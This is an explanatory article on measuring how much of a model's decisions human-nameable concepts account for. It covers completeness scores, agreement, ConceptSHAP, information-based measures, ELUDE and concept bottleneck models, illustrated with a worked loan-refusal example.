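# Measuring how much of a model's judgment human-nameable concepts account for

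## What is being measured, and why it matters for explaining decisions

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a model's decisions in terms of properties people have words for. A model here is a program that takes in the facts of a case (a loan application, an X-ray, a defendant's record) and returns an output such as "will repay" or "fracture". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's rule by fitting it to past cases, often a great many. The fitted rule may respond to things people recognise, such as a missed payment, and also to regularities nobody has named, such as a pattern across forty entries in a bank statement that occurs with default slightly more often than chance would predict. Researchers measure how much of the model's judgment the recognisable properties account for on their own, and call the remainder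 the gap.

Loan refusals are a practical example of the question. A US lender that turns down an applicant has to state why. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, provides sample notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, including a form with a section for the "principal reason(s)". The CFPB accepts a phrase as short as "length of residence", but the reason has to be accurate. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. "Insufficient income" would be inaccurate on that notice, since the current income was sufficient, but "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" would be acceptable.

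That bank knew its reason and only had to word it properly. A lender that relies on a model may not know which features of an application affected the output, and some of those features may have no name.

### The basic terms

A label is the recorded answer for a past case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Accuracy is the share of cases not used in training for which the model's output matches the label.

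An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, the score of a guess that ignores the case. If half of all borrowers repay, such a guess is right 50% of the time. If nine in ten repay, predicting "will repay" for everybody is right 90% of the time, so a model that scores 91% is barely better. The ceiling is the best score attainable in the given setting. It is usually below 100%, because one of two people with identical applications may later lose their job and fail to repay. Nobody can observe the ceiling directly in most settings, so measures of the kind described below use the model's own accuracy as the top of the scale instead.

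A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in a case, such as "bone spur" or "missed payment". Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give the example of wheels, whose presence helps explain why a model classifies an image as a vehicle. Their formal definition is looser, and counts as a concept any function that assigns each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). They leave it to a separate evaluation whether the function means anything to a person. A vocabulary is the list of concepts or variables that a researcher uses in a measurement. Each result holds only for the vocabulary used, so adding a thirteenth variable to a list of twelve can change the figures even though the model has stayed the same.

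Many of these models are neural networks, which pass a case through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Researchers often look for concepts in the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) splits a network at an intermediate layer and treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The further a case's activations point in that direction, the closer the case is to the concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes one common way to find such a direction. A researcher collects examples that show the concept and examples that lack it, runs both sets through the network, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary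 represents the concept. Concepts used to explain loan decisions may not require this method, because information such as missed payments is already in the applicant's file.

Distillation trains a simpler model, the surrogate, to imitate the outputs of a complex one, often called the teacher. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) describes the hope that if the surrogate matches the teacher closely enough, people can use it to explain the teacher's predictions. But most common surrogates have to agree with the teacher only on a finite set of cases, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Distillation trains the surrogate on the teacher's output for each case instead of the label. So someone with a list of named loan variables can fit a predictor to what borrowers did or to what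 the teacher predicted they would do, and the two predictors will generally differ.

### A loan model and twelve named variables

Suppose a lender has a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay or default. (The lender and figures are invented.) Half of the 1,000 test applicants repaid, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The model is right 85% of the time. A researcher fits the best predictor she can using only twelve named variables, including income, missed payments and years at the current address, and it is right 78% of the time.

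The completeness score is the share of the model's accuracy above the baseline that the vocabulary recovers:

(78 − 50) / (85 − 50) = 28 / 35 = 80%

Yeh and colleagues' formal definition, which covers concepts inside a network, has the same form. The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy minus that of the best predictor that uses only the vocabulary, here 85 − 78 = 7 percentage points. The score is a proportion that also depends on the baseline, so a 7-point gap does not determine it. With a baseline of 70%, the same two accuracies would give a score of 8/15, or about 53%.

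Both figures also depend on the researcher's skill, because "the best predictor" in practice means the best one somebody found. A better method might get 80% from the same twelve variables. Ignoring chance variation in the test cases, the 7-point gap is therefore an upper estimate for this vocabulary, and the 80% score is a lower estimate.

Agreement, which researchers also call fidelity, is the share of cases in which a concept-only predictor gives the same output as the model. Neither number measures it, because it depends on whether the predictor and the model are wrong about the same applicants. Measuring it requires comparing their outputs applicant by applicant.

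The model is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 applicants and the predictor about 220. There are only two possible outputs, so when both are wrong about the same person, they agree. If all 150 of the model's errors are among the predictor's 220, the two differ on only 70 people. If they share no errors, they differ on 150 + 220 = 370. Each shared error removes two disagreements, so they agree on 630 people plus twice the number of shared errors.

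| Errors in common | Both right | Only the model right | Only the predictor right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | 780 | 70 | 0 | 150 | 93% |
| As many as chance would give | 663 | 187 | 117 | 33 | 69.6% |
| None | 630 | 220 | 150 | 0 | 63% |

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out the general limits to compare people with image-recognition networks. For two decision-makers with accuracies p and q, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is at most 1 − |p − q| and at least |p + q − 1|. If their errors are independent, the expected share is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.85 and q = 0.78, these formulas give the 93%, 63% and 69.6% in the table.

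A completeness score of 80% fits every row of the table, because the people only the model gets right always outnumber the people only the predictor gets right by 70. That gap can come from 70 people whom only the model gets right, or from 220 such people offset by 150 whom only the predictor gets right. The difference matters to someone who has to write refusal notices. Each disagreement is an applicant for whom the twelve variables point to the opposite decision, so reasons drawn from them would justify an outcome the model did not produce.

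We can't tell from arithmetic which row is realistic. For two predictors fitted to the same kind of data, the upper part of the range seems more likely to me, because agreement below 69.6% requires the predictor to do especially well on the people the model gets wrong.

 

Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of quite different designs made errors on the same pictures far more often than chance predicts. On two of the kinds of picture tested, though, networks and people shared errors only slightly more often than chance predicts. Measuring agreement is still more useful than guessing at it.

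Two unrelated predictors can also agree often just because both are accurate. If each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of cases. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* with three unrelated models that are right in 55%, 75% and 95% of cases. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases and the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, but that doesn't make the 75% model a better imitation. As a control, the researchers distil one surrogate from the teacher and another, by the same procedure, from an independently trained teacher. If both agree with the original teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general competence rather than from imitating that particular teacher.

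Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. In the loan example, kappa can range from about −0.22 to 0.77. It cannot reach 1 because the two accuracies differ, so Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, advise reading it alongside both accuracies.

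### Agreement and accuracy in real measurements

Outside invented examples too, a surrogate can imitate a model closely yet predict the real outcome much less accurately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then distilled it into a linear surrogate, which only adds up weighted variables. He scored each by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a predictor accounts for. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, which was worse than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the costs. These are single figures from one network and one dataset, so their exact sizes deserve little weight.

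Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices supports the same conclusion. He trained the network on the middle 80% of homes by income and distilled it as before. The surrogate tracked the network about equally well in that middle group and in the top tenth (roughly 0.65 in both). It predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group but more accurately in the top tenth, which was outside the network's training range.

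Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a second network of identical design. As they enlarged the set of images used for imitation, the student's agreement with its teacher rose and its accuracy fell. With few images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so more accurate than a single student, agreement and accuracy rose together. This setup is closer to the loan case, where the model is better than the predictor, though Stanton and colleagues caution that closer imitation does not always help even then. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

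These quantities are easy to mix up because papers use the same terms for different comparisons. Kůr and colleagues note that the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues counts a success when the concepts lead to the true label, while the "model completeness" that Kůr and colleagues define concerns how well the concepts recover the model's outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites a study that computes fidelity against either the true labels or the model's predictions. A reader who sees "80% complete" in a paper has to check which comparison produced it. It is safest to use "completeness score" for recovered accuracy and "agreement" for matching outputs.

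Even perfect agreement between a predictor and a model would not show that they reach their decisions the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list but get there by different steps. A predictor built on twelve named variables could match every one of the lender's decisions while the model relied on something else that is correlated with those variables.

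Yeh and colleagues suggested that the completeness score can help show how much of what a network has learned may not be "understandable" to humans. On that reading, the 20% that the twelve variables fail to recover would matter to the refused applicant, who has a claim to reasons in words and might be getting reasons for only part of the decision. It would also matter to the lender, which has to vouch for those reasons.

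## The completeness score: how much accuracy a set of concepts recovers

Yeh and colleagues designed the completeness score for cases where a researcher must first find the concepts in a model's activations, unlike the lender's twelve variables, which were already in the applicant's file. For example, the researcher might suspect that an image classifier responds to stripes or bone spurs.

### From activations to a score

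The method splits the network at an intermediate layer into a first part, φ, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part, h, which turns the activations into a probability for each class. The whole network is f(x) = h(φ(x)). The calculation then has six steps:

1. Divide the input into parts. In VGG-16, a well-known image network, one late layer produces 49 groups of 512 activations, and each group corresponds to a square patch of the picture. In text, a part can be ten consecutive words.
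2. Represent each concept as a direction in the space of a part's activations. For VGG-16 that means a list of 512 numbers.
3. Take the dot product of each part's activations with each concept: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.
4. Set every value below a chosen threshold to zero, since a low value shows only that the part is not close to the concept. Then rescale the values for each part to a standard length. The results are the concept scores. With ten concepts, 490 concept scores take the place of 25,088 activations.
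5. Train a map, g, from the concept scores back to the activations. Yeh and colleagues used a network with two layers and 500 hidden units (the values it computes along the way).
6. Run h, unchanged, on the reconstructed activations and count how often the predicted class is the correct label.

The completeness score is

η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a_r)

Here v(x) is the concept scores, y is the correct label, "argmax" picks the class with the highest probability, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. "sup_g" means the best accuracy that any map g can reach. The completeness score is the same ratio as 28/35 in the loan example, and economists use a ratio of the same form to judge theories of human choice.

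Yeh and colleagues kept h, rather than taking the simpler route of training a fresh classifier from the concept scores straight to the label, because the result then depends on the network they want to explain and because training g alone takes much less computation. If a researcher drops both halves of the network, the score measures how well the concepts predict the labels in the dataset, not how much of the network's accuracy they recover. Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, did roughly this for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. They grouped similar activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the cluster. Their "completeness score" is the tree's plain accuracy, with no baseline and no division by the network's accuracy. They report an average of 0.753 over seven datasets. On a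 two-class task with a 95% accurate network, a plain accuracy of 0.753 would give only about 0.56 in the formula above, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

Yeh and colleagues start from the idea that a complete set of concepts should let one recover the network's output, but their formula counts predictions that match the correct labels. A high score therefore does not guarantee high agreement with the network, as in the loan example. The score can even exceed 1, because g learns from the labels and may correct some of the network's mistakes.

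A completeness score depends on several choices the researchers make. A reviewer of the Yeh and colleagues paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, listed the design of g, the number of concepts, the threshold and the layer at which to cut the network, and objected that the paper's advice for choosing the layer was to move back from the output until the user is "happy". The reviewer accepted the reply, but the score still depends on these choices. Yeh and colleagues' 2022 review restates the score without the threshold. Two completeness scores for the same network are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices.

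### Why the shares do not add up concept by concept

A completeness score generally can't be divided into shares for each concept, so if twelve concepts score 80%, there is no fixed part of that score that comes from missed payments. Yeh and colleagues show why with an example built on XOR ("exclusive or"). Suppose an input has m yes-or-no properties, each present half the time and independently of the others, and the model outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all m properties can always predict the output, so the full set scores 1. Someone who knows all but one can do no better than guess, because the unknown property flips the answer half the time, so any m − 1 concepts score 0. With twenty properties, a researcher who had found nineteen would measure a score of 0, and the last one she found would appear to explain everything, whichever property it was.

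Another of the paper's reviewers called this example pathological, since a subset of concepts usually gives partial information and the score reflects it. XOR rules are rare in loan files, but a more ordinary rule has the same effect. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady income and no missed payments, and that each condition holds for half of them, independently. A quarter get approved, so always guessing "refused" is right 75% of the time. If we also know whether each applicant has a steady income, the best guess is still right 75% of the time, because those without one are certain to be refused and the rest have a 50% chance. Measured against that baseline, each variable scores 0 by itself and the two together score 1. The income variable is informative, since it settles half the applications, but information improves accuracy only when it changes the best guess.

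To divide the score anyway, Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has won together. They call the result ConceptSHAP. The credit that goes to concept c_i is

s_i = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {c_i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in it. The second bracket is the rise in the score when c_i joins that subset. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before c_i. So a concept's credit is its average contribution when the concepts arrive in random order. ConceptSHAP is the only way of assigning credit that meets four conditions:

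- The credits sum to the score of the full set (efficiency).
- Two concepts that contribute equally to every subset get equal credit (symmetry).
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero (dummy).
- If one adds two completeness measures together, the credits add too (additivity).

With two concepts in the XOR example, each adds 0 to the score when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets a credit of one half. With m concepts, each gets 1/m. This is a sensible convention, but a concept's credit does not show how much the score would drop without it. If two concepts are exact duplicates and either one alone gives a score of 1, each adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each again gets one half. Yet removing one of the two XOR concepts lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing one duplicate leaves it at 1.

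The formula also requires a score for every subset of the concepts. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but 53 have about nine quadrillion, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the values with kernelSHAP, a regression method that uses a sample of subsets.

### What the experiments found

The method also searches for the concepts it scores. Training adjusts the concept directions and the map g together so that the network predicts the correct label as well as possible from the concept scores. Two other terms in the training objective pull each concept towards the patches or phrases closest to it and push the concepts apart. A person then looks at the examples closest to each concept and decides what, if anything, they have in common.

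Yeh and colleagues first tried this on artificial pictures, where they knew the right answer. Each picture contained up to fifteen shapes, five of which determined its labels through rules such as "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". The researchers then asked twenty graduate students to look at the ten patches closest to a discovered concept and pick the shape that the patches shared. Eight students judged each method. They identified all five relevant shapes every time with the new method's patches, but averaged 3.75 with patches from k-means, a standard clustering method, and 3 with patches from ACE, an earlier concept-discovery method. So the search can recover nameable concepts when such concepts determine the label. But the students all knew some machine learning, and a cross or a triangle is easier to name than most things in a photograph.

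The next test used a network with 90% accuracy on Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of fifty kinds of animal. The search began with 70 concepts. The researchers dropped one of any two that pointed in nearly the same direction, which left 53. The completeness score stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of training settings. If random guessing is right 2% of the time, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about 81% accuracy, roughly 9 points below the network's.

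Some of the 53 concepts are easy to name. One has patches of grass as its closest examples and matters for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another resembles a grey asphalt road. Named concepts can thus reveal unwanted behaviour in a classifier, in this case that it partly recognises animals by their background. Yeh and colleagues displayed only concepts whose closest patches lay very near the concept direction, so the published pictures show the more coherent ones. In a small test, ten people saw four patches for a concept and chose a fifth from three options. They were right 73% of the time, against 60% for concepts found by k-means and 33% for guessing. The test covered only three of the method's concepts, so it is weak evidence about the other fifty.

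A network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. With a 50% baseline, that score corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8% using the concepts alone, about 1.2 points below the network's.

| Concept | Frequent words in the closest phrases | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, ever, awful, waste | 0.280 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 |
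| 3 | movies, like, see, love | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 |

To check that the concepts affect the network, Yeh and colleagues added five of a concept's closest phrases to the end of every test review. The network's average output, where higher means more positive, had been 0.516. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from concept 1 and 0.364 with concept 2, and rose to 0.594 with concept 3 and 0.678 with concept 4. Random sentences barely changed it (0.498). The concepts' effects all go in the expected direction. ConceptSHAP gives concept 2 the most credit, although concept 1 moves the output much further. The researchers guess that concept 2 catches mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses.

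The four values in the table sum to 0.901, but by the efficiency condition they should sum to 0.97. Rounding can account for less than 0.01 of the difference, and the paper doesn't explain the rest. One possible cause is the baseline, because Shapley values strictly sum to the score of the full set minus the score of the empty set. The empty set would score above zero if one kind of review were more common in the test set, since always guessing that kind would beat 50%. To explain the gap, though, that guess would have to be right on 52.8% of the 12,500 test reviews, which is very unlikely if they are a random draw from a balanced collection. The estimation method is another possible cause, although kernelSHAP in its usual form forces the credits to sum to the correct total. The unexplained discrepancy of 0.07 is a reason not to rely on small differences between the credits.

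A more important reservation is that the score of 0.97 belongs to four directions in the activations, not to the names people gave them afterwards. Concepts 1 and 4 are plainly harsh criticism and strong praise. Concept 3 is harder to name. Yeh and colleagues describe it as discussing the plot without praising or criticising the film, but "love" and "good" are among its frequent words, and one of its closest phrases contains "i hate". Someone who marked where each named concept occurred in the reviews would not reproduce the concept scores exactly, and might well predict the labels less accurately. Yeh and colleagues say that a very high score with incoherent concepts may mean that the network relies on things that are hard to explain. A score for discovered concepts therefore needs a separate judgment of whether the names fit.

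A researcher can also name the concepts before computing the score. In the 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues suggest labeling some concepts, computing the score, and labeling more if it is too low. This fixes the vocabulary before the measurement, but a direction in the activations can still carry more information than its name. They also note that a random direction already has some predictive value, which is one way scores can come out too high.

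### Replacing the label with the model's output

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) starts from three requirements for any measure of a concept's influence on a model. The total influence must be a sum over individual cases. Splitting one case into two must not change the total if both keep the original's concept value and output and their probabilities add up to the original's. A case must contribute more when the concept and the output agree. Any measure that meets the first two requirements is an average, over all cases, of some function of the concept and the output.

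They then treat the completeness score as a special case, with the model's own output in place of the correct label. Their reason is that whether a loan applicant later repaid is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession influenced the decision. Because the model always matches its own output, the accuracy in the denominator becomes 1, and the main term in the numerator becomes the best agreement with the model's output that the concepts allow.

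For a single yes-or-no concept c and a model h with two outputs, both coded as +1 and −1, Feng and colleagues prove that this agreement is

S = ½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| × P(c(x) = ℓ)

where ℓ takes the values +1 and −1, and E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ] is the model's average output among cases with that concept value. The proof rests on a simple observation. A predictor that knows only whether the concept is present can give one answer for each of two groups, and its best answer is whatever the model says most often in that group.

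Suppose that 30% of applicants have a missed payment, and that the model predicts default for 80% of them and repayment for 65% of the others. The average outputs are −0.6 and +0.3, so S = ½ + ½ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.695. Counting directly gives the same result, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.695. Missed payments alone reproduce the model's decision for about 70% of applicants. The calculation doesn't require training a map g or looking inside the network, so an outsider could do it for a proprietary model, given its outputs.

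The theorem covers one concept, but the same reasoning extends to twelve yes-or-no variables if each combination of values counts as a group. There are 4,096 combinations, so with 1,000 applicants many groups would contain only one person, and the majority answer in a group of one always matches the model's. An analyst would therefore have to estimate the majority answers on some applicants and measure agreement on others.

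Feng and colleagues interpret the completeness score as a measure of sufficiency, or how far knowing the concept determines the output. Necessity is how regularly the concept is present when the model gives a certain output. For a model that recognises Persian cats, "belongs to the cat family" is necessary for the output "Persian cat" but far from sufficient. The reasons given for refusing a loan could fail to be sufficient or necessary, and the completeness score tests only for sufficiency.

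### Missing concepts and noise

Another version of the score uses information instead of accuracy. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. In the lender's two-condition rule, a person who knows nothing about an applicant has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the decision. Knowing whether the applicant has a steady income reduces that to 0.5 bits on average, so the change in entropy reflects the partial information that accuracy missed.

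There are two ways to define a complete set of concepts in these terms. One is to ask how much uncertainty about the label Y remains once the concepts C are known, which is H(Y|C). Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, write that an incomplete set implies H(Y|C) > 0. The other is to ask how much the full input X would add once the concepts are known. This is the conditional mutual information

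I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a set complete when it is close to zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the same kind of subtraction for a narrower purpose, to estimate how much a network's internal version of the concepts reveals about the label beyond the true concepts.

The subtracted term matters whenever the input does not settle the label. Take a group of applicants who have identical values on all twelve variables:

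| Repayment within the group | Uncertainty given the twelve variables | Uncertainty given the whole file | What the file adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% repay, and the rest of the file does not help | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Half repay, and the rest of the file shows exactly who | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half repay, and the rest of the file separates a 90% group from a 10% group | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

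In the first row, the vocabulary has everything the file could supply, but H(Y|C) is still 0.47 bits, so a researcher who relied on it would look for a missing concept that does not exist. The third row has both sources of uncertainty, and only the subtraction separates them, into 0.53 bits from missing concepts and 0.47 bits from noise.

Verghese and colleagues' definition is consistent with the rest of their set-up, because they assume that known and unknown concepts together determine the label. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the input determines the label, so imperfect predictions reflect insufficient concepts rather than noise. This is reasonable for the species of a bird in a clear photograph, but not for loan repayment, bail or the course of a disease, where the outcome lies in the future.

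Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice. Annotating every training example with many concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. For example, a model limited to a list of animal features without "scales" will do badly on reptiles. Methods that automatically propose concepts in ordinary language do not fully solve the problem, since models restricted to those concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks.

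I(Y;X|C) is hard to measure because it requires H(Y|X,C), the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor with the whole input. Nobody has such a predictor for images or long records, so researchers have to substitute the best model they can train. The completeness score makes the same substitution when it divides by the network's accuracy instead of by 100%. If the network has missed something in the input, neither calculation will reveal it.

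The difficulty disappears if the target is the model's output instead of the label, as in the version by Feng and colleagues. If the model always gives the same output for the same file, knowing the file leaves no uncertainty about the output, so the two information measures are equal. Any uncertainty about the output that remains when the concepts are known comes from something in the file that the concepts leave out.

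## Splitting a model's predictions into a named and an unnamed part

A completeness score measures how much a vocabulary leaves out, but doesn't show what is missing. To find out, some researchers write each prediction as the sum of two parts, one based on named concepts and the other on unnamed features of the activations. They can then count the unnamed features they need and look at the images where each is strongest. They can split a trained network this way or design a network with the two parts separate from the start.

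### Splitting a finished network

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) splits an image classifier's score for a class into a weighted sum of named concepts and a residual that the concepts do not account for. For "movie theatre", the concepts include silver screen, stage and seat. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, point out two limits of the method. It does not allow negative weights, so a concept can never count against a class, and the residual has too many dimensions to inspect easily.

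Their own method allows negative weights and squeezes the residual into a few features. It requires pictures in which people have marked each concept as present or absent, and it has two steps:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's chosen class from the yes-or-no concept labels alone. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the model uses few concepts.
2. Keep those weights fixed and add a second linear model that uses r unnamed features. Each feature is a weighted sum of the network's activations, and training picks the features that help the combined model match the network most often.

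The combined model gives each class a score,

s(x) = W·c(x) + V·U·φ(x)

where c(x) is the list of concept labels for picture x, φ(x) is the activations just before the network's output, U turns those activations into r features, and W and V are weights. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Since both steps aim at the network's output, the results are agreement figures in the sense used above.

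The researchers fit the concepts first because, if they fitted both parts at once, the unnamed part could copy the network's last layer and the concepts would contribute nothing. This order credits the concepts with every decision they can reproduce, including decisions that the network may reach in another way. So for a sparse linear model, the concept-only figure is a generous estimate of the vocabulary's share.

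Ramaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a network that sorts photographs by type of scene. They used about 20,000 pictures from a different collection, ADE20k, which has labels for objects and their parts, and kept the 112 concepts that occurred in at least 150 of the pictures used for fitting. To find a ceiling, they fitted a linear model directly from the activations to the network's output on the same pictures.

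| Task | Concepts used | Agreement, concepts only | Agreement with unnamed features added | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 6 | 95.7% | not needed | 97.7% |
| 16 groups of scenes | 29 | 46.2% | over 70% with four, over 75% with eight | 78.0% |

The six concepts in the first row are sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. Sky has the largest weight and counts towards "outdoor", and floor counts towards "indoor". Everyday words can therefore describe almost everything this classifier does.

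With sixteen groups, the concepts fall 31.8 points short of the ceiling, and eight unnamed features recover at least 28.8 of those points. The ceiling is 78% rather than 100% because it comes from a linear model fitted to fewer than 12,000 borrowed pictures. This doesn't show that the activations lack information, since the network's output is a fixed function of them and a flexible enough model of them would match it every time.

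The 46.2% is also an average over very different groups:

| Group of scenes | Share of the network's cases that the concepts reproduced |
|---|---|
| Homes and hotels | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings and towns | 93.5% |
| Water, ice and snow | 60.6% |
| Forest, field and jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplaces | 14.2% |
| Shops and restaurants | 12.4% |
| Cultural and historical places | 6.5% |
| Cabins, gardens and farms | 4.7% |
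| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Indoor transport; indoor sports and leisure; indoor cultural places; mountains, desert and sky; outdoor man-made places; outdoor fields and parks; industry and construction | 0.0% each |

In seven of the sixteen groups, the concept-only model reproduced none of the network's decisions. The plain average of the sixteen rates is about 21%. The overall figure is more than twice as high because the test pictures include many homes and hotels.

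Because of that imbalance, the result should also be compared with a baseline, which Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report. Always answering "home or hotel" would agree with the network on every picture it puts in that group, so this baseline would score the group's share of the pictures. That share is at most 46.7%, because 99% of the group already counts towards the 46.2%. If it were 35%, the concepts would recover 11.2 of the 43 points between the baseline and the 78.0% ceiling, or about a quarter. Dividing 46.2 by 78.0 ignores the baseline and gives a much more favorable 59%.

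Some of the zeros seem to come from concepts missing from the list. For indoor sports and leisure, the only concept that received any weight was "sky", whose presence lowers the score, and the absence of sky doesn't distinguish a bowling alley from a museum. But mountains, desert and sky also scored zero, even though "mountain" was on the list and had one of the larger weights for that group. The penalty on weights and the shortage of such pictures probably contributed to that zero. A low agreement figure can therefore result from a poor list of concepts or from using a good list poorly.

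The unnamed features were partly nameable. With only one or two of them, the pictures that triggered each feature most strongly had no obvious common theme, presumably because each feature had to represent several things. With four, one feature responded to castle-like buildings and another separated out pictures of people eating. With eight, some responded to shop windows or golf courses. In heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction, the regions behind the unnamed part overlapped less with the labelled objects than those behind the whole network's prediction did (6.5% against 8.8% on average), and often lay near the edges of the picture.

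Explaining finer distinctions takes more unnamed features. Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained the network's choice among all 365 scene types, using 660 concepts. The network chose 121 of these types more than 25 times each. The concept-only model never correctly identified 46 of the 121, and it reproduced the network's choice in over 80% of cases for only eight, including kitchens, bathrooms and skyscrapers. Adding 32 unnamed features raised agreement with the network above 65%, and adding 64 raised it above 70%.

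Their last test used a bird classifier with named concepts inside it. This was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as wing colour and then chooses a species from those predictions alone. One would expect the concepts to account for nearly all of its decisions, but a linear model with 112 bird concepts matched only 29.4% of its outputs. For an ordinary network trained on the same photographs the figure was 26.6%. The bottleneck model did need fewer unnamed features to pass 80% agreement, 8 against 32. (The introduction of the paper gives 16 for the bottleneck model, but the results and the appendix give 8.)

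Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that models of this design are still far from fully interpretable. For each species, they also compared the ten most important concepts in their linear model with the ten with the largest weights in the bottleneck model. On average, only two concepts were the same. One reason they suggest is leakage, where a concept's numerical value carries more information than its name. The labels they used may be another reason, depending on how the bottleneck model learned its concepts.

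### Models that decide from named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older approach that had become less accurate than ordinary neural networks. In these models, one part, g, turns an input x into one value per concept, and another part, f, turns those values into a decision, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues build one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match labels people have provided. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct the bone spur value and see how the diagnosis changes.

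They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels, and g separately learns to predict the concepts. In the sequential version, f learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. In the joint version, both learn together, and a setting determines how much errors on the concepts count relative to errors on the final decision.

The first test case used 36,369 knee X-ray examples, with ten clinical variables as concepts and a grade of arthritis severity as the target. The second used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts.

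| Model | Knee X-rays, typical error in grades | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays there is no accuracy gap, and the joint and sequential bottlenecks do slightly better than the ordinary network. The vocabulary suits this task unusually well, because radiologists use the same variables to assign the grade that the model learns to predict. On the birds, the gap is 2.4 points for the joint version and between 6 and 7 points for the others.

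The gap on birds comes from errors in reading the concepts off the photographs, not from a lack of concepts. Koh and colleagues found the labels for individual photographs noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the majority label. If more than half of the photographed crows had black wings, all crows were labeled black-winged. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a linear predictor given the true labels for all 112 concepts identified the species 100% of the time. A bottleneck model has to predict the concepts from the photograph. Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential versions got 3.4% of the concepts wrong, or about four per bird, and some of those mistakes led to the wrong species.

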